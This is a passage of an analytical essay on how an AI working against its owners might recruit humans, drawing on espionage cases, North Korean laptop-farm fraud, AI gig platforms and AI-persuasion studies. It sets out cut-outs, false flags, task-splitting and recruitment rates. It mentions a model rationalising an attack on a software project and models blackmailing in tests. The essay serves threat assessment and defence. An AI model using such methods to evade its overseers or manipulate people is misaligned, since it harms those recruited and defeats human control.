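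A false flag protects the principal, whoever ultimately wants the job done, by misleading the recruit about who that is. It also attracts people who would refuse the real principal. In one of ICCT's cases, after an arson attempt failed, the Russian handlers posted a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the house. Someone who hated Russia might have taken that job. Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst who thought he was helping Taiwan, might have refused if he had known he was helping China.

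These methods suit any principal whose identity would put people off or bring in the police. An AI working against its owners would have both problems. Besides posing as a company or a cause, it could hire a human cut-out to open a bank account, rent a room or meet people. But the cut-out would have to know more than the other recruits, and so could reveal more.

Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely, because every intermediary is another person who can misunderstand an instruction, as Earl perhaps did when he acted before the handlers had confirmed. People also take shortcuts. *Russia's low-level agents*, Schuurman's full article, concludes that careless security by Russian officers makes it hard for Moscow to claim ignorance. Analysts traced the three $1,000 payments through one broker's cryptocurrency wallet, although each recruit could have been paid from a different one. An AI hiding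 from its owners might not survive such a lapse, whereas Russia can deny everything and carry on.

Recruits who don't know whom they serve also seem to do simpler work. All but one of the 26 Kremlin supporters in ICCT's data knew that they were serving Russian intelligence. These supporters took on more sophisticated, high-profile attacks and received several thousand euros for them. A principal that hides its identity can't draw on supporters' commitment in this way.

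### Christina Chapman's laptops

North Korea has hired strangers to help it earn money from foreign companies. International sanctions bar it from most trade, so it has thousands of its programmers get remote jobs at these companies under false or stolen identities. An American employer typically mails a new remote worker a laptop and expects it to connect from an American address, so the programmers pay Americans to keep the laptops at home and let them log in from abroad.

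Christina Chapman was living in a trailer without running water in Minnesota when she was recruited. She had taken a coding course and was looking for work. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, states that somebody wrote to her on LinkedIn in March 2020 and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company. In AARP's podcast *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, FBI agent Joe Hooper says she first failed an interview for a programming job with the same employer, which then offered her this role.

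From October 2020 to October 2023, an American woman received and plugged in laptops for North Korean IT workers, helped them log in and handled their paperwork. She also put their pay through her own bank account and forged signatures on their cheques. The FBI found more than 90 laptops in her house. The scheme brought in over $17 million from jobs at 309 American companies, and she charged $176,850, about 1% of the total. Gerut (2025), in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*, reports that she got so busy that she hired two assistants.

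Chapman knew she was taking part in a fraud. In August 2023 she asked the workers to find someone else to fill in their employment forms, writing, "I can go to FEDERAL PRISON for falsifying federal documents", though she was still willing to post them. Later that month a worker asked her to print a fake temporary driving licence and send it to New York. She agreed, beginning her reply with "If I'm just printing and sending". She seems to have distinguished between making a false document and passing one on, though the distinction made little difference to the fraud.

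She probably didn't know that the money was going to North Korea. Hooper says she had some sense that the workers were Chinese or in China. Her lawyers argued that she "did not fully understand the illegality" of the work, according to PC Gamer, but her own messages make that hard to believe. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025).

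Chapman had started as a recruit who didn't know whom she was serving, and she became a cut-out for two assistants who didn't know either. In September 2023 a worker asked her to collect a security badge from an aerospace and defence manufacturer. She offered to send an assistant but warned him that the assistants didn't know about the "borrowed identities". When he admitted that he wasn't the man named on the badge, she complained that he was asking her to involve her assistant in something illegal. Three weeks later she received $200 for the assistant's trip.

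Some other hosts knew more than she did, and some knew less. Kejia Wang supervised at least five American hosts and travelled to China to meet people involved, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean, according to the US Department of Justice. Erick Prince hosted laptops and supplied workers to American companies for about four years, and he knew the workers were abroad and using false identities. Prosecutors say he placed at least three. A young woman called Lexi hosted laptops for months without realising what they were for. Rubrik (2026), a security company, reports that she contacted the FBI the night after a journalist knocked on her door. Hooper says that publicity about Chapman's case led other hosts to contact the FBI too.

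Someone like Lexi is more likely to become a witness than a defendant, so court records make hosts look more complicit than they probably are on average. The records also show that hosting can look like an ordinary job for years. Chapman had clients, invoices and a monthly income, which made her work easier to think of as a job than repeated arson would be.

The scheme is especially relevant to AI because the North Koreans became insiders by applying for jobs and didn't need to recruit an existing employee. Some then stole data. Gerut reports that they already use AI to manage a dozen or more false personas at once. An AI system that can do a programmer's job remotely could get inside a company in the same way, and the only human help it might need is someone to host a laptop. Employers could stop much of this by checking identities properly. One fake licence in Chapman's case misspelled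 "sex" as "sax". Three attempts to get into American government agencies failed because the agencies checked more carefully.

### AI agents that hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people openly. On the website RentAHuman, people list their skills and location, and AI agents search the profiles and assign people tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that workers are paid in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. Typical jobs include making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

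Plenty of people are willing to sign up. RentAHuman claims more than 776,000 workers, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Signing up takes only a few minutes, though, and early on, when the site claimed over 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*. The site has also had far more workers than work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried for two days and earned nothing. The platform has claimed nearly 11,500 tasks, according to We Got This Covered's *Terrifying new website lets AI rent humans to run its errands*. The worker and task counts come from different dates, but together they suggest dozens of registered workers for every task.

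The site is better evidence that people are willing to work for an AI than that they will reliably do the work. A $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office drew 30 applicants, but nobody had done it when Landes wrote. Some workers told Newsweek that working for an AI gave them the "ick", but they had joined anyway. They knew the employer was an AI because the site advertises it, but workers usually can't see which person or company set up the AI agent, or why they are being asked to photograph a particular building.

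Apparently no published study has tested whether these workers would refuse a suspicious job. The closest evidence comes from people with human employers. Chapman refused to fill in federal forms but kept doing the rest of the work, while Lexi stopped altogether once she understood. Both had been doing the work for months or years by then, so a worker's conscience may protect the public less than one would hope if the job looks normal at first.

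Some people are also experimenting with AI as a manager. RentAHuman lists an AI-managed laundromat among the live trials in its profile at Y Combinator, an American start-up investor. The company says such trials help it learn how AI agents hire workers, spend money and recover from mistakes. This shows that someone has put an AI in charge of a business with physical work, but a company's own advertisement is poor evidence of how well the trial went or how often a human had to step in.

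An AI agent could place an advert on an ordinary jobs site, without needing a special website, because consumer AI agents can now send emails and buy things through accounts that their users connect. Applicants would have no particular reason to ask whether the employer was a person. Chapman apparently worked for three years for people whose real names and nationality she didn't know.

The law offers little help so far. JURIST points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so an agent that hires someone can't sign a contract or be held liable for breaking one. A court could presumably look for the human or company behind the agent in most cases, but that would be much harder if the agent had acted without its owner's knowledge or the owner had deliberately stayed anonymous.

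### Which tasks can be split up

A principal can keep its workers ignorant if it can divide the job into parts that each look harmless. Laptop fraud is easy to divide this way. The services that the FBI says Americans provide include receiving laptops, setting up remote access, reshipping equipment, opening accounts and attending online interviews, and a different person could do each. Robert McMillan, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said on AARP's podcast that the North Koreans themselves sometimes use one person to send out applications, another to do the interview and a third to do the work.

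Sabotage can be split into harmless-looking tasks only up to a point. Photographing a railway line or delivering a box can seem innocent, and RUSI counts such errands as sabotage when they form part of a hostile operation. But somebody has to light the fire, and that person knows it is a crime even if a false flag hides who ordered it. The same is true of murder and of most espionage, because an employee who copies a secret file for a stranger knows this breaks the employer's rules, whoever the stranger claims to be.

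Dividing a task also makes it less reliable. If five strangers each have an 80% chance of doing their part, the chance that all five succeed is only 33%. If the principal can replace each person once, that chance rises to 82%. Errands such as posting a parcel usually allow a second attempt, but a break-in may not, because the owner might change the locks after the first attempt fails.

Someone also has to keep track of all the parts. Chapman did much of this for the laptops in her house, and knew about the fraud as a result. An AI could coordinate the work itself, so that none of its workers saw more than one piece. Banks, delivery companies and job platforms might still notice the pattern. The FBI began looking into Chapman after a single employer complained about one worker's address, and then found that many companies were sending equipment to the same house. Spreading the laptops across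 90 houses would have made the pattern harder to spot, but any of the 90 hosts might have become curious and called the FBI.

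## Directing agents, and how they fail or are caught

Someone paid $40 to collect one parcel needs almost no supervision. But a human agent inside a ministry may work for years, and a handler has to decide what to ask for, judge whether the answers are true and keep the agent willing to continue.

### What a handler does

At a meeting, the case officer draws out everything the human agent has learned since the last one and sets the next tasks. Burkett says that for every hour on the street, a case officer spends many more writing up the last meeting, preparing for the next and reviewing cases. The officer also trains the agent to collect information and travel to meetings safely, and tries to convince the agent that the service has other sources, which presumably discourages bargaining.

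Human agents need reassurance because they can rarely discuss the work with anyone else. An officer might tell a nervous recruit how others got documents out, or talk about Ryszard Kuklinski, a Polish colonel who spied for the CIA. Some recruits become so committed that they endanger themselves. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, went on spying for Britain and the United States after it was clear that the Soviet authorities were closing in on him.

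An agent's work is usually dull and tiring. The agent has to do an ordinary job well enough to keep their access while secretly doing the handler's work. Some agents burn out or break down. Their reports dwindle, or they make so many mistakes that the handler suspends contact to protect them both.

Burkett lists signs of how much influence an officer has over a recruit. It is a good sign if the recruit names their own sources, admits to not knowing things, follows instructions about meetings and hands over material that would get them into trouble. It is a bad sign if the recruit declares some subjects off limits, but the signs alone don't show whether that recruit is tired, frightened, inventing things or working for the other side.

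A handler may not know everyone in the network. Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant in West Germany, sold NATO war plans to Hungary and recruited other soldiers to help. One of them, Roderick Ramsay, then recruited more without telling Conrad, according to *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019).

### Why a report is hard to trust

Intelligence services use spies to learn things they can't see for themselves, so they often can't check what the spies report. A false report may be an honest mistake, an invention by someone who wants to be paid, or a message written by the other side's security service.

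Juan Pujol, whose British codename was GARBO, was a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. MI5's *Agent GARBO* recounts that he approached the British three times in 1941 and they turned him away. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to London as a spy. Instead he went to Lisbon, where he made up reports "from London" using a guidebook, some reference books and a few magazines. He also invented sub-agents. In one report he claimed that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine", and the Germans apparently didn't know enough about Glasgow to doubt it.

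A service can test a recruit by asking questions it already knows the answers to, or by comparing the recruit's reports with aerial photographs, intercepted messages and other spies' reports. It can also question the recruit in person. For example, someone who claims to have walked out of occupied France should know whether there was a ferry or a bridge at a particular river.

These tests catch agents who make up their reports more easily than double agents, whose controllers can supply true answers. Suppose 80% of a genuine spy's minor reports prove correct, and the other side makes sure that 80% of a double agent's do too. Checking any number of these reports won't help the handler tell the two apart.

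A spy service learns more by asking for something that the other side would hate to lose. When Aldrich Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, the KGB could be fairly sure he was genuine, because no service would sacrifice so many people to make a double agent look good. But timing can make even a valuable secret harmless. Before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, Pujol, by then working for MI5, reported that a convoy had left Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 had the letter postmarked well before the landings but made sure it arrived too late to be useful. The Germans replied that his last reports were "magnificent".

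### The Double Cross system

During the Second World War, Britain took control of almost the whole German spy network in the country. MI5's *World War II* reports that about 115 German agents targeted Britain and that MI5 caught all but one, who killed himself before he could be caught. The figure is unusually good evidence because it comes from captured German records, which would also show any spies MI5 had missed.

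MI5 turned some German spies into double agents. Each had a case officer who knew every detail of the case, and from January 1941 a committee met weekly to decide which secrets the double agents could give away. Most of what they sent to the Germans had to be true. If the Germans asked for a report on a factory, MI5 tried to send the double agent, or a substitute, to look at it as a real spy would. The Germans covered much of the cost, sending about £85,000 during the war.

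Pujol reached London in 1942. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, eventually ran 27 imaginary sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. The Germans in Spain had so much to read that they made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain.

The deception mattered most in June 1944. Three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, Pujol reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. The Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there throughout July and August, and in late July they awarded him the Iron Cross.

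That is MI5's account of its own success, and Pujol was easy to believe because Hitler already expected the invasion near Calais. The Germans were much less willing to believe a real spy who brought bad news. Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet in Turkey, photographed thousands of secret documents for them in 1943 and 1944, and they paid him in counterfeit notes. Camp says Nazi leaders were reluctant to accept the documents' implication that the Allies might win. The foreign minister decided that the documents showed a rift between the Allies.

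German intelligence officers had a personal reason to believe their spies. Each officer could recruit and run his own, and his standing depended on how good they seemed, so he defended them when his superiors in Berlin doubted them. The British once ran a double agent badly on purpose, hoping the Germans would see through him and conclude that their other spies were genuine, but the Germans kept trusting him.

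The British also had a lot of luck. After France fell in 1940, Germany had few ways to get new spies into Britain, and the British could read enough secret German messages to see which reports Berlin believed. MI5's success in running Germany's spies didn't protect it from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside MI5 at the same time.

MI5 had to manage the home life of even its best double agent, Pujol. His wife was unhappy in London and wanted to return to Spain, which put the operation at risk. He and MI5 tricked her into thinking the British had locked him up, and he was "released" on the understanding that she would stop interfering. The National Archives considers that she suffered the most from his work.

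### How long known spies last

Herbig gives figures for how long known American spies lasted, grouped by when they began.

| Length of spying | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| One to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Herbig calls the decline in long careers "heartening", but the drop between the first two groups came entirely from the rise in early interceptions. Among spies who passed something, the share who lasted at least five years was 40% in the first group, 42% in the second and 25% in the third.

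That later fall may be partly an illusion. Someone who began spying in 2012 couldn't have spied for five years by 2015, and a spy who began in 2005 and was still undetected would be missing from the data. The authorities have had decades longer to discover long careers that began before 1980.

Some of those caught never had a real handler. Jeffrey Charlton, a retired Lockheed engineer, offered to sell secret documents about US Navy programmes for $100,000 in an FBI sting. Such cases show that the FBI is good at catching amateurs, but they show little about how long a trained recruit would avoid being caught.

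Some agents in Europe still spy for many years. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) reports that Viacheslav Morozov, a professor at Estonia's most prestigious university, spied for Moscow for 14 years. The Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023) describes two men who spied for Russia for ten years.

Notes from Poland reports that Poland's security agency opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as it opened from 1991 to 2023. Russia has probably sent more people, many of them low-level agents, but Poland has also had more reason to look for them.

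### How spies come to light

Spies come to light in several ways:

- A defector, or a source inside the service they work for, names them.
- Investigators watch an embassy or a known intelligence officer and see who makes contact.
- Investigators intercept or decode messages.
- The spy spends money that nobody can explain.
- A relative, friend, colleague or accomplice talks.
- The spy confesses.

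About half of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage had been exposed by information from inside the foreign intelligence service, according to *Treason 101*, an undated US government security guide. A recruit can do very little to prevent this. Pyotr Popov was careful with his money, but George Blake, a British intelligence officer spying for the Soviets, probably betrayed him. Exposure can also come long after the spying stops. Robert Lipka, a former US National Security Agency employee, was arrested in 1996, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

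Unexplained wealth is useful evidence only if someone reports it. Conrad, who made more than $1 million, bought expensive furniture, dressed his daughters in designer clothes and showed off his gold coins. Ramsay could spend $1,000 in a night. Conrad also asked at least four colleagues to join an illegal money-making scheme, and none reported him. One later said, "I just figured that Old Clyde had something going". West German police arrested Conrad in 1988, at least 13 years after he started spying.

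A former roommate helped convict Hassan Abujihaad, the sailor whose ship's route turned up in the home of a jihadist publisher. When Abujihaad heard in 2004 that British police had arrested the publisher, he blurted out "I think this is about me!", started crying and soon began destroying his videos and emails. The roommate, Derrick Shareef, told investigators about this two years later, after his own arrest for planning an attack on a shopping mall.

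Public records probably understate the role of intercepted messages in catching spies, because governments hide their methods. Taylor and Snow (1997) point out that prosecutors tried Julius Rosenberg, who spied on the American atomic bomb project, without using the most damaging evidence against him. That evidence included decoded Soviet telegrams, and using it in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them.

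Some discovered spies never reach court. Ferenc Katrein, a former Hungarian counterintelligence officer interviewed by Panyi (2024), describes trying to turn a Russian intelligence officer into a double agent before resorting to expulsion.

### An AI as the handler

No publicly known spy appears to have had an AI handler, but an AI would suit parts of the job. It could answer a frightened recruit at any hour and never lose patience. The British concluded that one case officer could manage at most two major double agents, because each case involved so many details. The files on Pujol ran to more than fifty volumes. An AI could search a record that long before every reply, even with thousands of recruits. It would also never move to another post, so recruits wouldn't have to get used to a new handler.

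Defectors exposed half of those American spies, and an AI working alone would have no colleagues who might defect. But a developer who could read the AI's messages might find every recruit at once, whereas a defector usually knows about only some of a service's cases.

In 2025, OpenAI investigated a romance-baiting gang and, from its use of ChatGPT alone, could follow the fraud from the first public comments to the requests for money. Investigators couldn't see whether anyone paid, though a bank or cryptocurrency exchange might have been able to. An AI handler would leave traces with every company that supplied its computing, accounts or payments, far more than a case officer leaves by talking to a recruit in a moving car.

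An AI handler would also depend on what its recruits chose to send, much as the Germans in Madrid depended on Pujol's letters. A fabricator today could add convincing fake photographs. The AI could compare reports from several recruits, but agreement between them would prove little if one security service controlled them all.

Police who arrested a recruit could keep replying from the recruit's phone. An AI might notice a change in style, because it could compare the replies with every earlier message. The British avoided this problem by letting double agents write their own messages, and police could do the same with a cooperative recruit.

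An AI might be less likely than a German officer to defend a bad source, because it has no career to protect. But an AI trying to make its plan work might still explain away doubts about a recruit, much as Claude Mythos 5 used poor arguments to justify continuing its attack on a software project.

### Which defences work

Bank delays give victims time to think or talk to someone. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud. This should help most against fraudsters who rely on panic, as in sextortion. It should help less in romance baiting, because a victim who has trusted the fraudster for months may tell the bank that nothing is wrong. The effect of the delays is hard to measure because, in the same month, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud. Bank delays would not stop a saboteur's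 cryptocurrency payment if it never passes through a bank.

OpenAI banned the 2025 gang's accounts and shared its findings with other companies, but its report gives no figures on whether the gang stole less afterwards. Bans haven't ended the trade, as OpenAI was still finding new romance-fraud networks in 2026, including another in Cambodia. A ban only slows human scammers, who can carry on without their chatbot, but it would stop an AI handler that ran on the banned account unless the handler had another way to run.

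Conrad's case shows how much staff reporting could help. If each of the four colleagues he approached had been 50% likely to report him, the chance of all four staying silent would have been about 6%. In another case, one employer's complaint led the FBI to Christina Chapman's laptops. The American government offers up to $500,000 to people who help stop espionage. But these examples can't show how often staff notice something and don't report it, because unreported suspicions usually leave no record.

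A two-person rule requires two people to approve or carry out a sensitive act. If 20 people hold keys to a laboratory and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a recruiter, requiring two of them cuts the recruiter's chance of success from about 2% to about 0.02%. The rule is weaker if the first recruit can bring in a friend, as Conrad did. If the first recruit had a one-in-ten chance of winning over a colleague, the recruiter's chance of success would be about 0.2%.

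The NSA said it would adopt a two-person rule for system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. Nobody can count the thefts that the rule has prevented, but in one clear example from software, Mythos 5's malicious code needed a human maintainer's approval, and the maintainer refused. The rule fails if the second person approves things without looking at them.

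Meeting in person is a better way to check that a contact is human than asking or making a video call. An AI can deny being one and fraud gangs can fake a face on video, but a meeting in person is much harder to fake. Employers can also check documents and references independently, as the American agencies that kept out North Korea's workers did. However, an AI handler could hire someone to go to the meeting, and a human contact may be just as dangerous, as Tai Shen Kuo was to Gregg Bergersen.

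## How fast an AI could recruit, and how many people

Bank delays, staff reports and counterintelligence have more chances to stop a recruitment that takes months than one that takes an afternoon. An AI could write to thousands of people in an afternoon, but each of them would still read, think and decide at human speed.

### How long each method takes

The table shows the time from first contact to a first useful act. Only the typical time for romance baiting is well documented, and it comes from the insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues. The other typical times are rough guesses from known cases.

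| Method | Fastest known | Typical | What it needs | What AI has done | What still needs a body, a group or a reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid errand | No published times, probably hours | Hours to days | Money and a plausible task | Advertised jobs and assigned them to people | The errand itself |
| Paid crime | From graffiti to an alleged murder plot in under three months | Days to weeks for small acts | Money and people short of it | Nothing public beyond automated menus | A record of paying, if recruits are to return |
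| Affection by text | A week for a harmless app, about two months for military secrets | Weeks to months | A persona and daily attention | Won more trust than human partners over a week | Meetings, if the target insists |
| Case officer in person | Under two years | Months to years | Meals, favours and patience | Researched strangers and written first emails | The officer's presence and a service that can protect the recruit |
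| Volunteers | The first meeting, if they bring something | The same | A way to make contact | Drawn confidences from users who came unasked | A reputation for paying and keeping secrets |
| Cult | Three weeks to join | Months to years before a serious act | A cause and constant company | Won strong attachment from some users | Housing, meals and fellow members |
| Threats | Hours | Hours for money, unknown for anything else | A secret and a believable threat | Blackmailed fictional executives in tests | Guards, if the work takes months |

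The quick methods mostly get people to hand over money or do simple tasks. Methods for obtaining guarded secrets are slower, except when someone volunteers, and a recruiter can't choose when that happens or what the volunteer has access to.

### Time and throughput

The time it takes to gain a first recruit is the time the recruiter takes to find and contact people (outreach time) plus the time a person takes to trust the recruiter, decide and act (human time). An AI could cut outreach time to minutes.

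The number of recruits per month depends on something else, which is how many conversations the recruiter can hold at once:

recruits per month = conversations in progress × share that succeed ÷ months each conversation lasts

A scam worker handles dozens of conversations at a time, according to Gressel and colleagues. If a worker has 24 conversations, each lasting two months, and 1% succeed, the worker would get one recruit about every eight months. An AI holding 10,000 conversations of the same quality would get 50 a month. Adding more computers would increase the number of recruits, but a typical recruit would still take two months.

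Large numbers help with speed in one way. Some people decide faster than others, so a recruiter who gets more recruits is more likely to get at least one quickly. Suppose 10% of people who eventually agree do so within two weeks. A recruiter who will get only one recruit has a 10% chance of getting that person within two weeks, while a recruiter who will get 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one in that time.

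An AI that is always available might also recruit people who like to talk more quickly, though the pace would still depend on how much time each person was willing and able to spend. If trust took 30 hours of conversation, a figure invented for illustration, someone who chatted for 15 minutes a day would need four months, while someone who chatted for two hours a day would need about two weeks.

Access to people may limit how fast an AI could recruit more than computing power does. Fraud gangs often pay $70 to $100 for the identity behind a social media profile. If each profile could reach 100 strangers before the platform blocked it, contacting 10,000 people would cost at least $7,000 in identities. Personalised messages to those people, written by an AI, would cost $300 at three cents each.

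### Three cases

The expected number of recruits is the number of people contacted multiplied by the share who get through each stage. The next table estimates this for three kinds of recruit: someone who does one innocent-looking errand, a devoted helper recruited over months, and an employee with access to a specific system. Every input is an illustrative guess with a low and a high value.

| | One errand | Devoted helper | Employee with access |
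|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 500–5,000 | 10,000–200,000 | 5–50 |
| Share who reply | 2–10% | 1–5% | 10–50% |
| Of those, share who stay in contact | 50–90% | 2–20% | 10–50% |
| Of those, share who agree | 50–90% | 0.1–5% | 0.1–10% |
| Of those, share who do it | 30–90% | 20–60% | 30–80% |
| **Expected recruits, all low to all high** | 0.75–365 | 0.0004–60 | 0.000015–1 |
| **Expected recruits, all inputs mid-range** | 17 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
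| Outreach time | 1 hour–3 days | 1 day–2 weeks | 1 day–1 month |
| Human time | 3 hours–2 weeks | 1–12 months | 2–36 months |
| Input that matters most to the number | People contacted | Share who agree | Share who agree |
| Expected recruits if only that input varies | 5–52 | 0.02–1.1 | 0.0004–0.04 |

"Mid-range" means the geometric mean, which is the square root of the low value times the high value. The model multiplies its inputs, so the input with the largest ratio between its high and low values has the most effect. The full ranges are wider than the likely range of outcomes, because a result at either end would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. Human time makes up most of the time to the first recruit in all three cases.

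**The errand** looks easy. Even with every input at its low value, a recruiter could expect about one success from 700 people. The number of people reached is the most important input and the easiest to raise, because an AI can advertise to more people for almost nothing. A recruiter who needs only one errand done will soon have enough applicants. The problem is then reliability, as with the parcel job on RentAHuman.

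In an early takeover scenario by Yudkowsky, which the forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes, the AI needs a recruit of this kind, at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". Based on the model, finding such a person seems to be among the more plausible parts of the scenario, provided the task looks harmless.

**The devoted helper** is much harder to recruit. The high estimate, that 5% agree, is close to Barker's 4% for workshop applicants, so it may be too high for people who answered a stranger's message. Nobody has good data on how many people would devote themselves to an AI.

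A popular chatbot could skip the first three rows. OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Applying the last two shares to that group gives between 240 and 36,000 helpers. This assumes a hypothetical AI that set out to recruit its users, and most people who are fond of a chatbot may never do anything for it. Still, it shows that much of the difficulty is in finding people who want to keep talking. The chatbot would, however, have to recruit through conversations that its developer can search.

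An AI's advantage in numbers helps least when the target is **the employee**, because only a limited number of people have the necessary access. With every input at its high value, the chance of recruiting at least one of 50 employees is about 64%. With mid-range inputs, it is about 0.4%. If an AI got three times as many people to agree as the mid-range inputs assume, the chance would still be only about 1.2%.

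The model also leaves out the risk of discovery. Suppose a recruiter approaches all 50 employees and one agrees. If each of the other 49 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report is 39%. If each has a one-in-twenty chance, it is 92%. The employees probably know each other, so a single report could warn everyone else. A patient recruiter would do better to study a few of them for a long time, as case officers do, but then human time is again the limit.

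### Does a more capable AI persuade better?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure changes in political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated how much they agreed with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes on average with an LLM that argued for one side, and rated it again.

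Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing power. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had already tuned for the public.

Training methods made a bigger difference than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then had it choose among at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so a criminal wouldn't need the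 largest model to get a persuasive one.

Newer models have done well against human campaigners. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, four LLMs raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The comparison with the video doesn't establish this, because a seven-turn conversation gives a persuader much more time than a video of up to a minute. Grok 4's result also weighs against their conclusion, because it was among the least persuasive models even though xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult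 general exam.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer contest. The AI and the humans both used typed conversation, and the best human persuaders could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
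| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and had researched them for about eight hours. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still about four points below the AI's. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

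The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An AI posing as a human would have to keep to much the same limits. The LLM in Gressel and colleagues' seven-day trial wrote messages of 10 to 30 words and waited before sending them. It still won more trust than the human partners, so gaining trust by listening may not depend on volume the way winning an argument does.

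There are some signs that AI persuasion has a ceiling. A summary by Bocconi University describes research in which modestly sized models rivalled the leading ones at writing a single persuasive message. In conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while the models in the 2026 contest, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 13. This comparison is only weak evidence that progress is slow, because the topics, instructions and comparison groups differed and the 2026 average includes an older model. People who already agree with a statement also have little room to move up the scale, so the questionnaire itself can create the appearance of a ceiling.

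### From an opinion to a crime

An AI's ability to change someone's opinion about tuition fees is weak evidence that it could get that person to steal a file. Even harmless actions don't follow opinions closely. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had LLMs ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Yet the models and strategies that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures.

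Arguments full of facts changed opinions the most but were the least effective at getting people to sign the petition, raising the signing rate by 16 points. Building up from small commitments raised it by 21 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 24. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. That is quite similar to recruitment, since recruiters also look for people who are already sympathetic. But signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and often earns approval from friends.

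The same is true of giving to charity. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI was much better at getting people to actually give more, but few people would miss such a small sum.

Most of the effect on opinions also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again, typically 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A recruiter who needed someone to act months later would therefore have to keep talking to them, which an AI could do.

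Persuasion also depends on the subject and the country. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that people who discussed food supplements with an AI that had a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read cards. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. An AI that argues well about investments in one country may therefore do badly on another subject or in another country.

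Still, a small shift in average willingness could matter to someone who approaches many people. Suppose willingness to commit a certain crime follows a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations above the average would do it, or about one in 32,000. If an AI could raise everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation, about one in 4,300 would do it. That is about seven times as many people, though more than 99.9% would still refuse. Nobody has shown that a conversation can shift willingness to commit a crime by this much, or that willingness follows such a curve.

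Ethics rules prevent researchers from testing this directly, so some measure whether models will try to persuade people. The research organisation FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that many leading models readily complied when asked to persuade other people to commit crimes. In the follow-up, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. These tests measure how well companies have trained their models to refuse, but not whether the models would have persuaded anyone.

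### Could a much stronger AI persuade almost anyone?

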